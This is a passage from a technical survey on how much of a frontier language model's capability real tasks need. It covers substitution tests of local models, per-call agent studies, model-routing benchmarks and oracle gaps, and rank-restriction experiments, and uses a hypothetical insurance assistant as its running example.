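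In another of their tables, the share of NaturalReasoning questions that at least one local model solves is only 63.0%, compared with 88.3% in the main results. A group of models cannot solve fewer questions than its best member, and GPT-OSS-120B alone solved 64.9%, so the two tables must differ in their models or their scoring. This is another reason the single-model figures are safer to use.

### Ties and reference answers

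Most chat messages, unlike exam questions, have no right answer, so for WildChat a language model judged each local answer against one from Qwen3-235B, then the leading open-weight model. The local answer counted as a success if it won or tied.

Counting ties as successes makes sense for a substitution test, because a replacement only has to be as good as the original. But it raises the scores and can hide differences between models. Suppose a judge compares two equally good models, declares a tie on 40% of queries, and splits the rest evenly. Each model then succeeds on 70%. A weaker model that wins 10%, ties 60% and loses 30% also gets 70%. If each tie counted as half a success, the scores would be 50% and 40%.

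The results also depend on which model supplies the reference answers. The reference model, Qwen3-235B, was 12.9 percentage points behind GPT-5 on NaturalReasoning, so a local model that ties with it has not necessarily matched a frontier model. On chat, GPT-5 equalled or beat the reference only 81.9% of the time, less often than GPT-OSS-120B, even though GPT-5 was clearly better on the other three tests. Either GPT-5 was worse at ordinary conversation or the judge preferred another style. The judge may have preferred Qwen's style, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues name GPT-4o as the judge in one appendix and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing local models' answers with its own.

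Matching a reference model is also different from meeting a quality floor. If Eva and the reference model both quote the wrong premium, they tie, even though the customer gets a wrong quote. And if the reference model's answer is excellent, a slightly worse one counts as a failure even if it would have satisfied the customer.

The same caution applies to the trend over time. The best local model covered 23.2% of queries in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The queries stayed the same, so weaker hardware and smaller budgets are now enough for work that recently needed a frontier model. But the test compared the 2023 model, Mixtral-8x7B, with chat answers from a 2025 model. People who used Mixtral in 2023 probably found far more than 23% of its answers acceptable, because they had no 2025 answers to compare them with.

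Local models also improved unevenly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues rated each query's demand by the size of the smallest model that could solve it. On reasoning questions that needed a model of more than 20 billion parameters, the share that local models solved rose from 7.9% in 2023 to 31.7% in 2025. On questions that no model in the labelling set could solve, about a sixth of the reasoning sample, it rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%. On chat, the 2025 models solved at least 92% of queries at every level of demand.

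### How closely the queries resemble real traffic

The WildChat prompts came from real users, but the even split between chat and NaturalReasoning queries was a design choice. GPT-OSS-120B covers about 77% of queries with that split, and would cover about 86% if nine in ten were chat.

The WildChat prompts also cover an unusual mix of subjects. Arts, design, sport, entertainment and media account for 47.1% of them, office and administrative support for 1.4%, and sales for 0.9%, so very few involve work like Eva's.

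Saad-Falcon and colleagues also removed prompts that were not in English, that were longer than 32,000 characters, or that a language model classified as malformed or unintelligible. These filters are sensible for cleaning a dataset, but a support desk cannot discard a customer's confusing message. Every query is also a single message with no earlier conversation and no tools, while Eva has to use details from earlier messages, such as which car the customer mentioned, and call the quote function with the right arguments.

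A small extension of the study covers multi-step work, using 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants that use tools, and 80 from TerminalBench, which tests work on a computer's command line. It mainly compares the same models on different hardware. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, solved 39.7% of the TerminalBench tasks on data-centre chips and 37.5% in compressed form on an Apple desktop. On GAIA, it solved 16.4% and 14.2%, respectively. This is decent evidence that a model loses little accuracy when moved to a desktop. The extension provides almost no evidence about whether a weaker model can replace a stronger one in such work, because it didn't test any of the three frontier models.

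### What the simulated savings assume

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day in which 80.2 million queries arrive at a system with four small models on Apple desktops and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. An oracle router sends 80.7% of the queries to the small models. Compared with sending everything to Qwen3-235B, this cuts energy use by 80.4%, computation by 77.3% and cost by 73.8%. With a router that chooses correctly 80% of the time, the savings are 64.3%, 61.8% and 59.0%.

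The second set of savings is almost exactly 80% of the first because the simulation assumes that every misrouted query goes to the large model. A routing mistake therefore wastes money but never produces a bad answer. Real routers also send some hard queries to small models, and the large model can then help only if something detects the failure.

The savings also depend on how busy the data centre is. The simulated data-centre chip handles 16 queries at a time. Larger batches would use less energy per query, which would probably reduce the savings.

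An oracle router that could use models of up to 4 billion parameters would cut costs by 65% on chat and 53% on NaturalReasoning without losing accuracy relative to Qwen3-235B. Raising the limit to 14 billion parameters would increase the savings to 89% and 69%. This suggests that on chat, models less than a tenth the size of Qwen3-235B can do most of its work.

### Testing each call in an agent separately

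An agent is a program that uses a language model and tools to carry out tasks, and it may call the model several times for one request. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these calls are narrow and repetitive, and that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters can handle them. They estimate that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agent frameworks, MetaGPT, Open Operator and Cradle, with MetaGPT at about 60%.

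Belcak and colleagues made those estimates by examining what each framework uses its model for and judging which uses a small model could serve. They did not test the estimates by swapping the models and counting the failures. They describe how a developer could switch to small models by logging the calls, grouping similar ones into tasks, tuning a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples of each task, and repeating the process as usage changes.

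They also answer the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They argue that developers can tune a small model until it is reliable enough for one task, and that agents break hard problems into steps so simple that broad understanding adds little. Whether the steps are that simple varies by agent and has to be tested.

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, did so for Wactorz, an open-source agent that controls devices in homes and offices. They tested nine models at five "call sites", the points where the program calls a model. The results for the best all-round local model and two models that Anthropic hosts were:

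| Call site | Cases | Gemma4 26B (local) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the kind of request | 36 | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Classify the action | 28 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Operate the devices | 116 | 94.8% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| Plan an automation | 50 | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Write code for it | 50 | 80.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

Kasnesis and colleagues compared the models case by case with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one model succeeds and the other fails. In code writing, Gemma4 26B and Sonnet 5 had ten such cases, and Sonnet 5 succeeded in all ten. If the two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to succeed in any of these cases, and the chance of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.002. The difference is therefore almost certainly real.

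The test found no significant difference at the other four call sites, but that doesn't show that the models perform equally well. In operating devices, for example, Sonnet 5 did better in all five cases where the models' results differed. Five cases are too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, because even a unanimous result has a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.06. An operator who wants to show that a small model is good enough needs a larger sample and should decide beforehand how much loss in performance is acceptable.

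Sonnet 5 is therefore clearly more capable than some calls require, but it has little or no capability to spare when writing code. A developer who uses one model for the whole agent has to choose one that can write the code. That is expensive in this system because 81% of the spending on hosted models goes on operating devices, where each call includes a list of every device in the building. Gemma4 12B, a mid-sized local model, gets 95.7% of those calls right.

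Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often a model makes the dangerous mistake of acting when it should do nothing. Some requests name a device that the building does not have. Gemma4 E2B, a small model, operated a different device in response to 87.2% of these requests. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, returned an empty list of actions in all 116 test cases and still scored 33.6%, because doing nothing was right in 39 of them. For Eva, the equivalent would be reporting separately how often a model gives a quote it should have refused.

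Kasnesis and colleagues then ran three versions of the agent in a real building, with a person judging the results. The version that used Sonnet 5 at every call site completed 40 of 46 requests. The version that used Sonnet 5 only for planning and code completed 39, at 28% of the cost, and the version that used only local models completed 36. The full Sonnet 5 version made some mistakes that the cheaper versions avoided. One request was to switch on the living room lights when the door opened. The full Sonnet 5 version turned on every light in the house, while the other two replied that there was no door sensor.

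### A tuned small model in a ticket kiosk

*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests models on a single bounded job, running a ticket kiosk for six real metro systems. The model reads the system's rules, calls tools for routes, fares and disruptions, and submits a result for the kiosk to display. Hendriks trained a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters on 600 successful examples from larger Qwen models, then tested it on 238 cases held out of training.

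The tuned model scored 91.3 on the parts that a program can check, such as routes and fares. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 at its highest reasoning effort, and the two GPT-5.6 models scored 90.6 and 90.0. Those differences are all within the margin of error. The tuned model trailed the other three by 0.7 to 1.5 points on the combined score, which adds qualities such as safety and the accuracy of advice.

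The frontier models kept an advantage on adversarial cases, such as a passenger asking for a scenic route that the operator has forbidden. GPT-5.4 was also much better at timing questions, although one of the GPT-5.6 models did worse on them than the tuned small model. An operator who checked only routes and fares would have judged the small model a perfect substitute and missed its weakness on adversarial messages.

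The untuned Qwen 3.5 models form a useful series from small to large:

| Parameters | Score on the checkable parts |
|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 61.9 |
| 2 billion | 74.2 |
| 4 billion | 89.3 |
| 9 billion | 89.4 |
| 27 billion | 92.3 |

Most of the gain comes by 4 billion parameters, and the model of that size is the sufficient model in the series for a floor of 85. The scores are averages of points earned, so 89.3 does not mean that 89% of passengers got everything they needed. Points are also fairly easy to earn, since a fixed script with no language model scored 84.6. The script did well on routes and fares but badly on timing, disabled access and changes of policy. Both the 4-billion-parameter model and the frontier score within about seven points of it.

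### Adapting the weaker model

Changing only the model usually favours the one already in use, because developers revise their instructions until that model stops making mistakes, and another model may make different ones. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark that adapted the instructions to each model. The cheap models' match with the frontier model depended on that adaptation, so they could have looked inadequate if the instructions had stayed the same.

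In Eva's case, new instructions that raised the small model's coverage from 87% to 92% would be enough to meet a 90% floor.

How much accuracy a developer can recover by adapting a system to a weaker model depends on which parts of the system they can change. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B in two existing personal assistants, and accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. Automatically tuning the prompts recovered only about 5 points. They then had a frontier model read records of the failures and propose changes to the prompts, tools, memory, settings and the small model itself, and kept only the changes that helped on separate test cases. This recovered 13 to 32 points. Across eight benchmarks, the resulting local systems came within 3.2 points of the best frontier model on average.

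A plain swap shows what would happen if the operator changed models tomorrow. A full refit is better evidence of how capable a model the tasks require, although in this case it needed a frontier model's help at the design stage.

Ordinary settings can also distort the result. With the settings Hendriks used for most models, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.6 points below the older Qwen3.5-27B. Giving each model settings that suited it narrowed the gap by about 2.7 points, partly because Qwen3.8 had been reaching a length limit before it finished reasoning.

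When a task is narrow and examples are plentiful, training can do far more than prompting. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a classifier that Airbnb uses to find content that breaks its pricing and payment rules. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged items that break the rules with the share of violations caught. Training a small Gemma model on hundreds of thousands of examples raised its F1 from 0.563 to 0.902, matching the best proprietary models. A much longer prompt only modestly improved models fast enough for the job.

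A comparison can also be unfair to the large model. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to identify relationships between people, places and other things in text. It scored 0.83 on general texts, while GPT-5.4, with a minimal prompt and no examples, scored 0.69. They warn that this does not make small models intrinsically stronger. An older kind of language model trained on the same task also beat GPT-5.4, so the training explains the result. Better instructions might have closed the gap, so the scores don't show that GPT-5.4 has no headroom on this task.

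Coverage figures leave out the cost of adapting a weaker model. Nambiar's cost figures exclude developer time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. At Airbnb, running the small model on a dedicated chip is cheaper than using the strongest proprietary models only above roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. A business with little traffic may sensibly keep a model much more capable than its tasks require, because switching to a weaker one would cost more than it saves.

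Operators don't have to make the small model handle everything, either. One of Nambiar's configurations sends difficult situations to a larger model.

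## What model routing studies show about surplus capability

A substitution test gives every request to the weaker model, including the ones it can't handle. A router can send those to the stronger model instead. Routing studies therefore show how well an ideal division of requests would work, and how close a real router comes when it has to choose before any model has answered.

### Choosing a model before any answer exists

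A developer building a router first runs every candidate model on thousands of example requests and records which answers are right. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes most routers as having two parts. A predictor estimates each model's chance of answering a new request correctly, and a selector picks the model with the highest estimate or the best balance between that estimate and cost.

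The simplest predictors, called k-nearest neighbours (kNN), look up similar past requests. An encoder, usually a small language model, turns each request into a list of numbers, and requests with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose a customer asks Eva, the insurance assistant, whether the policy covers a courtesy car. The router finds the 20 past requests with the most similar lists. If the small model handled 19 of them acceptably and the large model all 20, the estimates are 95% and 100%, and an operator with a 95% floor can use the small model. Other routers train a neural network on the same records, but they too predict from the request alone.

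RouteLLM (2024) is a router trained on records of which of two answers people preferred. It estimates the chance that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's, and calls the strong model if that chance is above a threshold. Raising the threshold sends more requests to the weak model.

### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade first sends a request to a cheap model, and a scoring program rates the answer. If the rating is high enough, the customer gets that answer. Otherwise, the cascade sends the request to a stronger model. FrugalGPT, from 2023, is an early example.

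If the small model costs 1 unit per request, the large one costs 20, and the cascade escalates a fifth of requests, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, plus the cost of scoring. A router that sent the same fifth straight to the large model would spend 4.8 units, and those customers would not have to wait for two answers. But the cascade can catch visible mistakes in the small model's answer, such as a missing premium, that nothing in the question predicts. It misses wrong answers that look right, because it then never calls the large model.

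### The oracle router and the best single model

Researchers usually compare a router with two reference points. The first is the best single model, meaning the one with the highest score over all the requests. An operator can match that score without a router. The second is the oracle router, which picks the cheapest model that answered correctly for each request, so it fails only when every model fails.

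In Eva's substitution test, at least one of the two models succeeded on 288 of the 300 requests. The oracle router would therefore score 96%, compared with 94% for the large model alone, and would need the large model for 27 requests.

The oracle gap is the difference between the oracle's accuracy and that of a real router or the best single model. Here the gap to the large model is two points, and it consists entirely of the six requests that only the small model handled. It measures failures of the large model that another model could have avoided. The surplus is in the 255 requests that either model could handle, which add nothing to the gap. A set of models can therefore have a small oracle gap and a large surplus. Routing papers mostly report the gap, so their headline figures need some conversion before they can be used to measure headroom.

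The oracle shows that a weaker model could have sufficed for a request. A real router shows whether the operator could have known that in advance, but only if it does better than chance. If Eva's operator tossed a coin for each request, expected coverage would be 90.5%, halfway between the two models' scores. A router that halves the large model's traffic while meeting a 90% floor may therefore be no better than chance at identifying hard requests. With a 94% floor, random routing could not send any requests to the small model without expected coverage falling below the floor. A router that keeps coverage at 94% and still sends most requests to the small model must be using some information about which requests that model can handle.

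### What routers saved in a common test

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routers, including a commercial one, because earlier studies had used different models and questions, which made their results hard to compare. The benchmark contains about 390,000 scored answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. One part uses 20 open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The other uses 13 flagship models from 2025, which vary widely in price, on ten harder datasets. The researchers trained the routers on 70% of the questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits.

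GPT-5 was the best single model in the flagship part. These are some of the results, with costs as a share of GPT-5's:

| Method | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | 6% |
| Random choice among the 13 models | 53.5% | 42% |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | 15% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | 47% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | 89% |
| Avengers-Pro, a cheaper setting | 66.2% | 70% |
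| Avengers-Pro, its most accurate setting | 68.6% | 106% |
| Oracle router | 85.7% | 18% |

Avengers-Pro did best. It sorts questions into 64 clusters by meaning and sends each cluster to the model with the best record on it, judged by both accuracy and cost. The cheapest setting that still matched GPT-5's average accuracy cut costs by 31.7%.

HybridLLM and FrugalGPT, which chose between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, were less accurate than GPT-5 alone. They were also cheaper, so it is fairer to compare them with random routing at the same cost. For FrugalGPT's budget, an operator could send a random 44% of questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B, and expect about 60.2% accuracy. FrugalGPT scored 59.7%, so its scoring program did no better than random routing on this benchmark. RouteLLM beat random routing at the same cost by about three percentage points.

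The commercial router, OpenRouter, averaged 49.7%, which Li and colleagues report as a relative drop of 24.7% from GPT-5. OpenRouter chooses from a list of models that users can't change. The list included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the router could have matched GPT-5 by always choosing it, but the list also included much weaker models. OpenRouter has no score on one of the ten datasets. On the other nine, GPT-5 averaged 65.6%, and a random choice from the benchmark's own 13 models averaged 55.0%. The weaker models on OpenRouter's list may therefore explain part of its poor result. OpenRouter also cost about 23% less than GPT-5 on those nine datasets, so it may have been set to balance accuracy and cost differently.

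The 31.7% saving is at equal *average* accuracy, but accuracy on individual datasets changed a lot. The cheaper Avengers-Pro setting in the table comes close to that saving. It scored 33.1% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software faults, where GPT-5 scored 16.7%. On τ²-Bench, which tests conversational agents that use tools, it scored 65.0% and GPT-5 scored 69.5%. In the average, the gain in programming helped offset the loss in conversation. τ²-Bench is the dataset most like Eva's work, and none of the router settings that Li and colleagues list matched GPT-5 on it for less money. An operator would probably not save a third on a support assistant without losing accuracy if the requests were as hard as these.

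In the flagship part of their study, Li and colleagues left out datasets that the models had largely mastered. This is sensible for comparing routers, but it removes the questions on which a flagship model has the most surplus capability. Most support requests are probably easier than the questions that remained, so the savings on routine traffic could be far larger than 31.7%.

### Why different routers reach similar accuracy

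Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. They built one of the benchmarks themselves, using 31,027 questions from 57 datasets and answers from nine models. The oracle router scored 82.7% on it, and the best real router scored 68.4%. The top five methods, including kNN, were within 0.07 points of each other. The leading routers were also close together and well below the oracle on the other benchmarks.

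They think the routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, and little about which model will succeed on a given question. Questions that only a few of the nine models got right made up 14% of the benchmark but accounted for about 65% of the gap. Two routers could choose different models on as many as 70% of a benchmark's questions and still have almost the same accuracy, because the questions on which only one of them succeeded were split about evenly between the two. Eight routers improved by 1.24 points on average when given 13 times as many training questions and a larger encoder that was also trained further, but they remained 13.3 points below the oracle.

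These accuracy figures come from routers that ignored cost, so they did not favor cheap models when expensive ones would also succeed. The 68.4% therefore does not directly measure surplus. The difficulty of prediction still matters, because an operator has to make the same prediction to know which requests a cheap model can handle. When Lu and colleagues included cost, the leading routers again got almost identical results.

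A router's failure to pick the best model does not prove that the request lacks the information needed to pick it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) distinguishes three gains over the best single model: what an oracle would achieve, what the best possible rule could achieve by reading the request, and what a trained router achieves. Researchers can measure the first and third, but usually not the second. With eight small models on four benchmarks, the oracle's gain was 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the best router achieved 7.5–14.4% of it. Shihab and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for a set of 11 policies, adjusting for the fact that the best policy was chosen after seeing the results. On all four benchmarks, the interval for the best policy's gain included zero.

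If Eva's operator trained a router and it failed to beat the large model, the small model might still be good enough for most requests. The router might be unable to identify which ones.

### How chance inflates the oracle

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose two identical models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other. Both are wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so an oracle that is credited whenever either model is right scores 91%. Because the models are identical, a real router would score 70% however it chose between them, and the 21-point gap is entirely due to chance.

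Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the general formulas. If model m has a chance p_m of answering a question correctly, the best a router can do by committing to one model is

R = max p_m

An oracle that sees one independent answer from every model scores

U = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_M)

where M is the number of models. For a router with accuracy q, the oracle gap splits into two parts:

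U − q = (R − q) + (U − R)

A better router could reduce R − q but not U − R, which comes from having several chances to succeed. Chen estimated U − R for 11 small open models, using 30 answers from each model to each question. The estimate was 0.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 3.5 on the harder MATH-500, and 5.1 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

The formula for U assumes that the models' successes are independent. The oracle would score 70% if the two 70% models always failed together, and 100% if they never did.

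Luck exaggerates surplus as well as the oracle gap. Suppose each of Eva's requests needs a 95% chance of success, and the small model has a 70% chance on each while the large model always succeeds. The small model is then too unreliable for any of the requests. In a single run, though, the oracle would give it about 70% of them and still get everything right, so the operator might conclude that the large model is unnecessary for 70% of the traffic. Some of the 255 requests that both models handled in Eva's test could be lucky successes for the small model, and the operator can only find out by running the test again.

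A cascade can benefit from some of the luck because it checks one answer before another model is called. With a perfect checker, a cascade of the two 70% models would reach 91%, as would running one of them twice. Where a program can check the work, a smaller model may be sufficient if it gets several attempts, even if its first-attempt success rate is below the floor.

### How much of the gap survives repeated runs

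Lu and colleagues tested whether luck explained the gap between the oracle and the best router. They collected ten answers to each of 5,000 test questions from each of the nine models, and counted a model as correct on a question if most of its answers were right. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of the gap remained.

Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, found far less to gain. The November study collected 30 answers to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems from three models. Two Nvidia reasoning models, Nemotron Nano (9 billion parameters) and Nemotron Super (49 billion), both got 96.1% of answers right, while Llama-3.3-70B got 76.2%. Picking the best model for each problem would raise accuracy by 1.27 points, to 97.4%. An oracle would gain another 0.59 points from luck.

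| | Lu and colleagues | Chen, November study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5,000 from a pool of 57 datasets | 500 competition maths problems |
| Models | Nine | Three |
| Starting point | Best router, 68.4% | Best single model, 96.1% |
| Treatment of repeated answers | Majority of ten | Success rate over 30 |
| Gap to the ideal choice | 13.3 points | 1.27 points |

The biggest difference is the room for improvement. Nemotron Nano failed on only 3.9% of answers, so no choice of models could have gained more than 3.9 points. The ideal choice would gain 1.27 points, removing about a third of its errors. In the study by Lu and colleagues, 13.3 points is about 42% of the best router's errors. The two results are much closer as shares of errors than as percentage points.

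Lu and colleagues' questions also cover a wider range of work, including reading comprehension, general knowledge, maths and code, so models have more ways to complement each other. On their 128 maths questions, the gap before repeated sampling was 6.5 points, less than half the overall gap. Chen's models are less varied too, since Nvidia derived Nemotron Super from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

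A majority vote is also an awkward way to remove luck. It removes lucky successes by models that usually fail, but it also treats models that usually succeed as always right. A model that is right 70% of the time has about an 85% chance of getting at least six answers out of ten right and so passing the vote. For the two identical 70% models, majority voting would raise the oracle's score from 91% to about 98%, although no router could exceed 70%. The 81.7% is therefore not a clean estimate of what the best possible router could achieve. Averaging the highest success rate on each question, as Chen does, comes closer, though it is slightly optimistic because it uses the same 30 answers to pick the best model and to measure how good that model is.

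Repeating a test doesn't remove every kind of luck. Reading comprehension and question answering make up about two-thirds of Lu and colleagues' test questions, and many of those are scored by how closely the wording matches a reference answer. A model whose usual phrasing happens to match will have an advantage on every repeat, and the oracle can take the best match from nine models. The gap for this group was 15.6 points. Nobody has measured how much of that gap is due to phrasing, so an operator shouldn't assume it all reflects differences in ability.

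Consistent guesses cause the same problem, as they did in the test of local models on MMLU-Pro. Shihab and colleagues turned off randomness in their models' answers and still found a 30.7-point gap on MMLU, where each question has four options, so some of the correct answers must be guesses. Guessing can't explain the 20-point gap on GSM8K, where a model has to produce a number.

An oracle's score is also unstable when a benchmark keeps only one answer per model. In Chen's November study, the score ranged from 97.4% to 98.6% depending on which of the 30 answers the oracle used, a range almost as wide as the whole gain from choosing the best model for each problem. Asking Nemotron Nano three times produced at least one right answer as often as asking all three models once, so using different models offered no advantage at the same number of calls.

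The November data contain better evidence about surplus than the 1.27 points, and they show plenty of unused capability even though there was little to gain from routing. All three models solved 243 of the 500 problems in every one of their 30 attempts, so even the weakest was highly reliable on nearly half of the benchmark. Nemotron Nano also matched Nemotron Super's accuracy in about a fifth of the running time.

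### Task type and the gains from routing

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested whether a simple fixed rule could replace a router. The study used 14 models available in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They answered 98 questions in each of English, Korean and Hindi, 294 in all. The questions covered seven types of task: knowledge, maths, following instructions, extracting data, calling tools, recognising when no tool applies, and coding.

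Lee ran everything twice with settings meant to make the answers repeatable, but 5.37% of the scores still changed. To reduce the effect of luck, Lee counted a model as correct on a question only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right. For 29 of the questions it missed, at least one other model was right. Assigning one model to each type of task would gain 21 of those 29. Choosing separately for each language would gain two more, leaving six for a more sophisticated router. With the assignments Lee adopted, the models got 262 questions right at $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

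Those figures are probably optimistic. Lee used the same questions to choose the assignments and to score them, with only 42 per type, so some of the chosen models may have scored best by chance. Each type's questions also come from a single dataset, so a model's score may reflect how well it handles that dataset's format more than how well it does that type of work.

In LLMRouterBench, task type explains much less of the gap than in Lee's study. Giving each dataset its best model raises accuracy in the flagship part from 66.0% to 69.2%, about 16% of the distance to the oracle. Requiring two correct runs can't explain most of the difference between the studies, because Lee's fixed assignments gained 19 of 31 questions with a single run. Harder questions and less reliable scoring may explain more. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, the best single model scored 77.2%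 and the oracle 99.5%. Some of that gap could come from the judge overrating one of the 13 answers to a question.

Task type explains the gain that routers actually achieve in LLMRouterBench. The best router reached 68.6%, just below the 69.2% from picking a model for each dataset. A fixed rule for each type of work may therefore give an operator most of the benefit of a trained router, and it is easier to check. The experiment on the building-control agent Wactorz used this kind of rule, keeping the expensive model for planning and code.

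Eva's operator could sort requests into quotes, simple facts such as opening hours, and questions about policy clauses, then measure headroom for each type. If nearly all the surplus is in quotes and simple facts, a fixed rule could capture it by sending policy questions to the large model and everything else to the small one. If the small model's failures are scattered across all three types, a fixed rule won't help much, and the operator would need a trained router or a cascade.

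### Applying a routing result to one deployment

A router that works on a deployment's own requests gives evidence of headroom. Suppose Eva's router sends 70% of new requests to the small model, coverage stays above the floor, and the small model does as well on its share as the large one would. The operator knows that at least 70% of the traffic doesn't need the large model. The true share could be higher, because a better router might find more such requests.

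If the router fails, the operator can run the small model repeatedly on the same requests to see whether it can handle them. Even ten successes in ten runs don't establish 95% reliability on a request, because a model with only a 74% chance of handling it would still succeed all ten times about 5% of the time. Combining the results for similar requests gives a more precise success rate for each type, though the average can hide a few requests that the model nearly always gets wrong.

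Savings from a published benchmark are poor evidence about a particular deployment, because they depend on prices as well as capability. For the same headroom, sending 70% of equally long requests to a small model cuts costs by 66.5% if the small model costs a twentieth as much as the large one, but by only 35% if it costs half as much.

Routing also leaves the system's maximum capability unchanged. A customer whose message looks hard enough can still reach the large model, including all the abilities that insurance work never uses. A routing study gives no information about those abilities because its questions don't test them.

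A router also cannot show which of the large model's abilities the hard requests depend on. Switching from a large model to a small one changes reading, arithmetic, knowledge and many other abilities at once. To find out which ones matter, researchers have to keep the same model and weaken one ability at a time.

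## Experiments that reduce one model's capability

A restriction test reduces a single model's capability step by step until its work falls below the quality floor. If Eva, the insurance assistant, still handles 94% of requests after its operator reduces some ability, those requests did not need the capability that was removed. The headroom is the difference between the full setting and the lowest setting that still meets the floor. Its unit depends on what the operator reduced, so each kind of restriction produces a separate measurement.

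### Limiting the rank of a model's weights

In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) applied the security principle of least privilege, or minimum necessary access, to the inside of a model. They define privilege as the calculations that the model can reach while it answers. Lowering privilege makes some of these calculations unavailable, whatever the prompt, whereas an output filter lets the model do the full calculation and then blocks the result.

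A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns in it. A grid in which every row is a multiple of the first has a rank of 1. Rauba and colleagues rewrite a matrix W as the product of two others, B and A. They pair each column of B with the matching row of A, and use only the first g pairs:

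W(g) = B_g A_g = b_1 a_1 + b_2 a_2 + … + b_g a_g

Here b_1 is the first column of B and a_1 is the first row of A. The product of each pair is a rank-1 matrix the same size as W, so W(g) has rank at most g.

For example, the matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5) is the sum of a matrix in which every number is 4 and a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With both pairs in use (g = 2), the input (1, 0) gives (5, 3) and the input (0, 1) gives (3, 5). With only the first pair (g = 1), both inputs give (4, 4), so the rest of the model receives the same values for both. Setting g back to 2 restores the difference. The factorisation is "nested" because every setting of g keeps all the pairs that the lower settings use.

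Dropping pairs from an ordinary model ruins it, because the model was trained with all of them present. Rauba and colleagues therefore trained their models further, each time at full rank and at one random lower rank. The models then predicted ordinary text almost as well at reduced rank as at full rank, except at the lowest ranks. Without this extra training, a restriction test would overstate how much capability a task needs, because damage from dropping pairs would make the model fail at ranks that could otherwise be enough for the task.

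The operator's problem is then to

minimise the average of g(x), subject to an average score of at least u_0

where g(x) is the rank used for request x and u_0 is the quality floor. This resembles the search for a sufficient model, with the settings of one model in place of a set of models. A rule called an allocator picks the rank. It can use one fixed rank for every request, or start each request at the lowest rank and raise it while the model is unsure of its answer.

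### Easy and hard items at low rank

Rauba and colleagues tested the method on three artificial true-or-false tasks: whether brackets balance, whether one string is longer than another, and whether a string contains a given substring. Longer strings and deeper nesting make the questions harder. On the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, accuracy on easy bracket questions stayed near its maximum at moderate ranks, while accuracy on hard ones fell sharply. The other two tasks showed the same pattern when they averaged results across Pythia-1B and two other small models.

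The figures below give accuracy and average rank for two of the models. They are averages over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

| Model and task | Full rank | Lowest rank | One fixed rank | Rank raised in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, brackets | 99% at 2,048 | 87% at 128 | 91% at 469 | 90% at 240 |
| Pythia-1B, length | 99% at 2,048 | 96% at 128 | 96% at 128 | 96% at 128 |
| Pythia-1B, substring | 100% at 2,048 | 76% at 128 | 92% at 597 | 89% at 291 |
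| Qwen2.5-0.5B, brackets | 99% at 896 | 92% at 56 | 93% at 75 | 94% at 73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, length | 99% at 896 | 71% at 56 | 92% at 485 | 90% at 223 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, substring | 100% at 896 | 78% at 56 | 93% at 299 | 90% at 178 |

Raising the rank in steps roughly halved the average rank on Pythia-1B's bracket questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also required running the model more than once on some questions.

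Pythia-1B compares lengths with 96% accuracy at a sixteenth of its full rank. Rauba and colleagues do not assume that a given rank corresponds to any particular ability, so this result does not show that the other fifteen-sixteenths is surplus capability. Comparing lengths is the least demanding of the three tasks for Pythia-1B but the most demanding for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Rank therefore measures only how much slack one model has on one task, and cannot serve as a common scale of task demand as a rubric or human working time can.

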